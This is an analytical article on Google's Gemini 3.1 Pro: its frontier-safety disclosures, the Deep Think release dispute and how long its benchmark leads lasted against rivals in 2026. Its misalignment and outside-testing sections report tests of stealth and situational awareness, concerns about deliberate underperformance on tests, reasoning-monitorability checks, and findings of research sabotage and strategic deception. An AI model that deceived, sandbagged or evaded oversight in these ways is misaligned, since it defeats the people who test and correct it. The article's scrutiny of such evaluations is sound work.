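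A model can beat the human solutions on average and still be below the alert threshold because the CCL requires it to automate the work of a whole research team, which includes choosing what to study and deciding whether a result is meaningful. RE-Bench instead gives the agent a defined goal and, on most tasks, a score it can check as it goes. An average can also hide uneven progress. If Google used the same five tasks for both models, the rise of 0.23 in the average equals 1.15 points in total (5 × 0.23), and one much better result could account for most of that.

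Google described Gemini 3 Pro's average as "substantially below" the alert threshold, but described 3.1 Pro's only as "beneath" it. The shorter wording may mean nothing, but without the threshold, readers have little other evidence of how close 3.1 Pro came to it.

### Misalignment

Google tests for two abilities that a model would need to undermine human control. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use facts about its own set-up, and stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight. Both sets of tests measure what a model can do when told to pursue a goal, but they don't show whether it would do so without being told.

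3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three of the awareness tests. Those three broadly check whether an agent notices the limits or oversight it is working under and acts on what it finds. Its results on the other awareness tests were inconsistent, and on stealth it did about as well as Gemini 3 Pro, which had passed one test in four. Google argues that a model would need only basic awareness but the stealth of a very skilled human to cause severe harm. If that is right, the model's ability to cause such harm is limited more by its stealth than by its awareness.

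Better awareness creates a problem for the tests, because a model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly. Google DeepMind found several transcripts in which Gemini 3 Pro clearly recognised that it was in an artificial environment, but found no deliberate underperformance when it checked. The card for 3.1 Pro reports no new check of this kind, although the newer model did better on awareness.

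Another safeguard is to read a model's written reasoning, which helps only if that reasoning is honest. To keep Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning reliable enough to monitor, Google DeepMind mostly avoided rewarding or penalising its content, though it did penalise excessive length. It found that 99.98% of the reasoning transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85% appeared informative about the model's output. The 3.1 Pro model card gives no comparable figures.

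### Ordinary content safety

Google also ran automated tests of everyday safety, such as whether the model follows its content policies. It gives only the changes from Gemini 3 Pro, in percentage points:

| Test | Change |
|---|---|
| Text safety | +0.10 |
| Safety in several languages | +0.11 |
| Safety with images | −0.33 |
| Tone of refusals | +0.02 |
| Unjustified refusals | −0.08 |

The plus and minus signs are ambiguous. Google DeepMind calls the figures changes in performance, which would make a plus an improvement, but it marks the first two "non-egregious", which fits failures. Those two are therefore probably tiny increases in policy violations, and the image result is probably a small improvement. All five changes are too small to matter much, and Google expects some variation between runs. Its specialist teams also tested the model by hand and found content safety similar to Gemini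 3 Pro's. The model met the company's launch requirements for child safety.

### The Deep Think upgrade without a safety report

Google published no safety results when it upgraded Deep Think on 12 February. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Encode, asked whether he had missed the safety document and wrote that it "seems nuts if they just didn't do one", given the jump in ability. He also argued that publishing safety tests invites scrutiny, so other companies will learn to publish nothing if they aren't penalized for it.

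Mowshowitz reported in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google, after correcting an initial statement, responded that the upgrade's extra ability did not trigger the requirements of its framework. Google said it had run additional safety tests anyway and would share them soon. Mowshowitz welcomed the tests but called both the delay and the claim that they weren't required unacceptable.

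Google seems to have kept its promise a week later, since the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reports a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode". The criticism of the timing is still valid, because customers were using the system before anyone outside Google could read the results.

It is less clear whether the framework required a new assessment. Google DeepMind commits to one when a new version has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Deep Think's ARC-AGI-2 score had nearly doubled, which looks material, but the framework leaves that judgement to Google, based on its own capability tests. It also contains no promise to publish results before a release. Its disclosure section says only that Google aims to inform governments if a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

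Google's earlier practice makes the February release harder to defend. In August 2025, it published a separate model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. In November, it gave safety testers access to the first Gemini 3 version of Deep Think before releasing it to subscribers, according to *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had prompted a similar dispute. Fortune reported in April 2025 that Google had released the model without a model card, apparently breaking its promises to the US government and international bodies. Those promises included reporting the results of dangerous-capability tests. Google published a card weeks after the release. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan) quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

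### Whether tests should count computation

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics of the Deep Think release were missing the point. His argument, which Mowshowitz quotes, goes roughly like this:

1. A model's ability now depends heavily on how much computation it uses to answer.
2. Anyone willing to build a suitable harness can make an existing model use more computation than Deep Think does.
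3. Abilities well beyond Deep Think's are therefore already available to such people.
4. Companies should test what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computation and a very good harness. If they had done this for Gemini 3 Pro, releasing Deep Think would probably have made little difference to safety.

Brown noted that most companies wrote their safety frameworks around 2023, before extra computation at answer time had much effect. He acknowledged that Deep Think gives casual users easier access to a good harness.

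Mowshowitz replied that the argument doesn't excuse a company from testing. If Google's harness is no better than what outsiders could build, he argued, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with an equivalent one at its release. If it is better, it needs its own tests. He also gave more weight to ease of access, because much of the difficulty in spending $1,000 well on one question is working out how, and a product that does this automatically gives a malicious user something new.

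The reply seems right to me on the narrow point, and Brown's proposal is still a good one. Both men also wrongly assumed that the upgraded Deep Think was Gemini 3 Pro with more computation. It ran on the stronger 3.1 Pro, so even a thorough test of Gemini 3 Pro would not have covered it.

Google's hacking tests come closest to what Brown wanted, since they compare the model with and without Deep Think and account for cost. In the other four domains, the card reports results only for Deep Think. That is cautious if Deep Think is always at least as capable, but the hacking results suggest it isn't. On RE-Bench, where each attempt has a two-hour limit, a slower mode might do worse. Results at several levels of spending would settle the question.

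### Summaries, methods and outside testers

Mowshowitz called the card's safety section a "quick summary" without details. He found it much better than nothing but a poor precedent for a model that might be among the most capable in the world. He also wrote, incorrectly, that the model had reached several alert thresholds, but the card lists only the one for hacking.

The card does refer readers to the report on Gemini 3 Pro, which answers much of the complaint about methods. That 25-page report describes the number of attempts, the tools, the design of the manipulation study and how Google checked for faulty tests. But it predates Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it has no results for that model and doesn't establish that Google used the same methods in February. Google had already given Gemini 3 Pro more tools and longer attempts than earlier models in the hacking tests, and it warned that this prevented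 a strict comparison.

Google's description of its documents supports the critics. Google DeepMind says on its safety page that its safety reports contain the full results and that its model cards summarise them. The card for 3.1 Pro, however, refers to a full report on a different model. Google had taken a similar approach with Gemini 3 Flash, but with a better reason. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* explains that Flash is less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, so if the stronger model was below every CCL, the weaker one should be too. The same reasoning cannot be used to infer a stronger model's safety from a weaker model's results.

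The card also mentions no outside tests for severe risks. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google had commissioned outside groups to test every domain using their own methods. The report does not name them, but Google DeepMind (2025) lists Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the partners that tested its models, including Gemini 3. These are some of their findings:

- On chemical and biological weapons, the model could save time for people with technical training but was of minimal and sometimes negative use to others.
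- In hacking, it was faster than people at some well-defined tasks but did worse on hard ones.
- It was better than earlier Gemini models at sabotaging AI research, but did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage.
- In certain limited circumstances, it showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception".

Google's experts accepted that the deception could affect users in rare situations, but thought severe harm very unlikely because Gemini 3 Pro was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. That reasoning is weaker for 3.1 Pro because its situational awareness improved. It would have been useful to know whether the tendency to deceive had grown or shrunk, since Google built 3.1 Pro from Gemini 3 Pro.

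### What Google published for Gemini 4 Argon

Google's disclosure for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 was far more detailed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more than 90 pages, including about 12 on weapons, 7 on hacking and 15 on manipulation, a subject the 3.1 Pro card covers in one sentence. Each of those parts has its own section on outside testing. The weapons part also examines whether the model recognised the tests or deliberately underperformed, and a separate chapter covers how well Google's safeguards resist attempts to get around them.

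On AI research, the Argon report covers what was happening inside Google as well as benchmark scores. It found no significant acceleration of the research process as a whole, but some parts were becoming automated, with people still involved. This evidence is much closer to what the CCL describes than an average score on five short tasks.

Part of the added detail reflects a rule change in April 2026, when Google published version 3.1 of the framework and added tracked capability levels. These levels trigger assessment and safeguards when a risk becomes significant but before a model reaches a CCL, according to frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google assessed Argon against them for weapons and loss of control. Under the version in force in February, reaching an alert threshold led to more testing and a response plan, which could consist only of further assessment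 if the model was still far from the CCL.

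## How long the leads lasted against rival models

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost its lead on ARC-AGI-2 after two weeks if GPT-5.4 Pro, an expensive version of OpenAI's next model, counts as a fair rival, and after nine weeks if it doesn't. It stayed at the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index for nine weeks, but for most of that time it was either tied or ahead by a fraction of a point.

### The order of releases

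The table lists the main releases by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic over twelve months, with their ARC-AGI-2 scores.

| Date | Model | Company | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 31.1% |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 52.9% |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 69.2% |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | — |
| 12 February 2026 | Deep Think upgrade | Google | 84.6% |
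| 17 February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 60.4% |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 77.1% |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 83.3% |
| 16 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 75.8% |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 85.0% |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 89.2% |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | 92.5% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 90.4% |
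| 13 August 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 84.6% |
| 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 | OpenAI | 95.0% |
| 13 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 91.3% |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | OpenAI | 95.8% |

The scores and dates from June onwards come from ARC Prize, which verified the scores. Some of the dates could be test dates rather than release dates. The spring entries rest on weaker sources. The dates for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 come from AI Stats, and the date for GPT-5.5 comes from There's An AI For That, a directory of AI products. Some scores on AI Stats are plainly wrong, but its 75.83% for Opus 4.7 is probably genuine because it matches exactly 91 tasks out of 120.

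### Who passed 77.1%, and when

OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 Pro 14 days after Gemini 3.1 Pro, and DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.4’s Higher Performance, Higher Price* reported that it scored 83.3% on ARC-AGI-2. The article gives Gemini's score as 74.0%, which conflicts with the verified 77.1%. The 74.0% probably belongs to the standard GPT-5.4, which AI Stats lists at 73.3%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro may be the wrong model to compare with GPT-5.4 Pro, which costs 12 times as much per token as ordinary GPT-5.4. According to *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, another DeepLearning.AI article, the next Pro version was GPT-5.5 with its reasoning done in parallel. Deep Think also reasons in parallel. If GPT-5.4 Pro did too, Deep Think is the better comparison, and it was still 1.3 points ahead.

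Gemini 3.1 Pro led among ordinary models until 23 April, 63 days after its release, when GPT-5.5 scored 85.0%. GPT-5.5 also beat Google's Deep Think by half a puzzle, at about a seventh of the cost per task. Deep Think had held the overall record for ten weeks.

The test has only 120 tasks, so the first models to score higher were not clearly better. These are their leads over Gemini 3.1 Pro by the same simple method used for the launch scores:

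| Model | Lead over 77.1% | Standard errors | How often chance alone would give a gap this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 6.2 points | 1.2 | More than one time in five |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.9 points | 1.6 | About one time in nine |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12.1 points | 2.5 | About one time in ninety |

Fable 5, released 110 days after Gemini 3.1 Pro, is the first model in the chronology whose lead is hard to attribute to chance.

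Gemini 3.1 Pro's nine-week lead was fairly long. Opus 4.6 had led the ordinary models for only 14 days when Google released 3.1 Pro. Fable 5 held the overall record for 30 days before GPT-5.6 took it and held it for 55. Opus 5 never held the record, although ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) confirms the model's score of 90.4% and calls it competitive with earlier leaders at a slightly higher cost.

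OpenAI led from 9 July until at least 20 November, with GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 each setting a new record. None of the three models led for months on its own. By then the margins meant little, because GPT-6.2 was only about two puzzles ahead of Google's best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 94.2%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's score also held up better than its rank. In ARC Prize's table, 21 of the 38 entries dated between 9 June and 20 November scored below 77.1%. Many of those are small or cheap models, but they also include xAI's Grok 4.7, released in September, which scored 61.4%.

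Google itself took almost six months to beat Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77.1% with another ordinary model, as far as ARC Prize's table shows. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.4% in July. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the third new Flash model in three months according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), scored 84.6% in August. This model from Google's cheaper line matched the February score of Deep Think, Google's most expensive mode, after 182 days.

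### When the same score became cheaper

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept its cost advantage for longer. GPT-5.5 cost $1.87 per ARC-AGI-2 task, compared with Gemini's $0.96, or $2.20 per solved puzzle compared with $1.25. Running the whole test with GPT-5.5 would have cost about $109 more and produced nine or ten more correct answers. That is roughly $11.50 for each extra answer, far less than the $169 or so that each of Deep Think's extra answers had cost.

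Another model probably matched 77% for less than $0.96 in July or August, but no published cost fixes the date. There are two main candidates:

- GPT-5.6, from 9 July. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, wrote that it scored above 90% "at a negligible cost per task" and was the most efficient model for its performance. He gave no figure in dollars, and after a year of tasks costing $10 or more, "negligible" could easily mean more than $0.96.
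- Gemini 3.7 Flash, from 13 August. Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives the discounted price of both Flash models as $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens. At that price, $0.96 buys 256,000 output tokens, more than three times the most that Gemini 3.1 Pro can have used on an average puzzle. Gemini 3.7 Flash could have been much more long-winded than 3.1 Pro and still cost less.

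Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 89.2% in September at the same price as 3.1 Pro. By then, 3.1 Pro was probably no longer the cheapest way to reach 77%.

### First place on the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis announced on launch day that Google was "once again the leader in AI", with Gemini 3.1 Pro four points ahead of Opus 4.6. DeepLearning.AI's March comparison also includes GPT-5.3-Codex, at 54 points. OpenAI had announced that model two weeks before Google's release, so Gemini's lead over existing models was closer to three points.

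In March, GPT-5.4 nearly erased Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead, scoring 57 to Gemini's 57.2, although its run cost $2,950 and Gemini's cost $892. The 57 must belong to the ordinary version of GPT-5.4, though DeepLearning.AI credits it to GPT-5.4 Pro. DeepLearning.AI's article says that OpenAI's model used twice as many tokens as Gemini, which would be about 114 million. At the Pro price of $180 per million, the output alone would have cost more than $20,000.

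Opus 4.7 then tied with Gemini at 57 in April, and GPT-5.5 took the lead a week later with 60. Some of Gemini's narrower leads ended sooner and others lasted longer:

- On Artificial Analysis's coding index, GPT-5.4 passed it in March by 57 to 56.
- On Humanity's Last Exam without tools and on MMMU-Pro, the image test, it was still just ahead of GPT-5.4.
- On the Omniscience Index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, it was still first in late April, with 33 points to 26 for Opus 4.7 and 20 for GPT-5.5.

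Gemini kept that last lead over GPT-5.5 because of how often GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer when it didn't have the right one. GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than Gemini, at 57%, but it gave a wrong answer in 86% of the remaining cases, compared with 50% for Gemini and 36% for Opus 4.7.

### Why later index scores are lower

Gemini's score fell from 57 to 46 in June because Artificial Analysis changed the index, not because the model got worse.

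The index seems to have changed again in early September. On 3 September Willison quoted Artificial Analysis as putting GPT-6 Astra at 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. Six days later, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gave very different results:

| Model | 3 September | 9 September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
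| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |

A new version of the index is by far the most likely reason that all three models' scores fell within a week, and the component tests support this. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) reported that Opus 5 scored 89% on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench. By 9 September the firm was using version 4.0, on which the best score was 59%.

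The change also affected the order of the models. Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by five points on 3 September but had no lead on 9 September.

Gemini's scores can therefore be compared with those of later leaders only within the same version. On 24 July, Opus 5 led with 61, followed by Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 46 on that version the month before, about 15 points below Opus 5.

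Epoch AI's index shows the same decline more clearly because it scores all models on one scale. Epoch ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro second of 162 models at release and now ranks it joint 42nd of 248. By Epoch's account, the model never led the index. Its score was still 156 in the latest estimates, but the best score had risen to 173. That 17-point gap is nearly as large as the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models Epoch uses to set its scale.

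### APEX-Agents

The end of Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead on APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal work, is harder to date. Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May, scored well above 3.1 Pro's 33.5%, but that result was probably among those Mercor later removed because the answers were hedged.

A safer date for the end of Gemini's lead is 24 July, when Anthropic released Opus 5. Opus 5 scored 43.5%, ten points above Gemini, a gap well beyond what chance would explain. The lead lasted about five months at most, and it may have ended much earlier, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already released several stronger models.

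### What the dates show about competition

OpenAI's releases did not come steadily closer together. The gaps between GPT-5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 were 84, 49, 77, 55 and 76 days. Counting smaller releases shortens some gaps, since GPT-5.3 came out only two days before GPT-5.4, but still shows no clear trend.

Google's schedule was less regular. It released 3.1 Pro 93 days after 3 Pro, and Gemini 4 Argon 236 days after 3.1 Pro. In between, it concentrated on its cheaper models, with four Flash releases in under four months. It then released Argon and at least three more Gemini 4 models within about five weeks.

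Leads were short mainly because several companies were releasing models at about the same pace. If three companies each release a major model every ten weeks, at unrelated times, a new one appears about every three weeks on average. Three rival models, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, came out between 19 February and 23 April. Gemini kept its ARC-AGI-2 lead over ordinary models through the first two releases, which both scored slightly lower.

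In late April, no company led on every test. OpenAI had the best results on the Intelligence Index and ARC-AGI-2, Google led on the Omniscience Index, and Anthropic led most of Arena's user-vote rankings, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was seventh for text and ninth for web development. The leads were still split in November, when GPT-6.2 held the record on ARC-AGI-2 but was second on the Intelligence Index.

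Models with downloadable weights were close to the leaders on the Intelligence Index but far behind on ARC-AGI-2. In February, the open model GLM-5 was seven points below Gemini 3.1 Pro on the index and two points above Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released 85 days earlier. In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was four points below the index leader. But it scored 60.4% on ARC-AGI-2, 32 points below GPT-5.6 and 17 below Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from five months before.

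### Commentators on Google's position

DeepLearning.AI argued in March that Gemini's low price, high overall scores and ability to process audio and video were "a formidable obstacle" to any company hoping to become the undisputed leader. OpenAI still took first place seven weeks later, with a model that cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, two and a half times Gemini's rates. The argument is stronger for customers who cared about price, since no model that spring is known to have matched Gemini's puzzle score for less.

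By April the same publication was advising developers to build software that let them swap models easily. The dates support that advice. Anyone choosing the top model on the Intelligence Index would have picked Gemini in February, GPT-5.5 in April, and Opus 4.8 by the end of May.

Alberto saw a deeper difference between the companies. He thought Google was pursuing AI with a better "world model" while OpenAI and Anthropic concentrated on software and agents. Release dates can't show whether he was right. Google's February announcement fits poorly with his view, because agents were the only area where the company promised further progress before general release.
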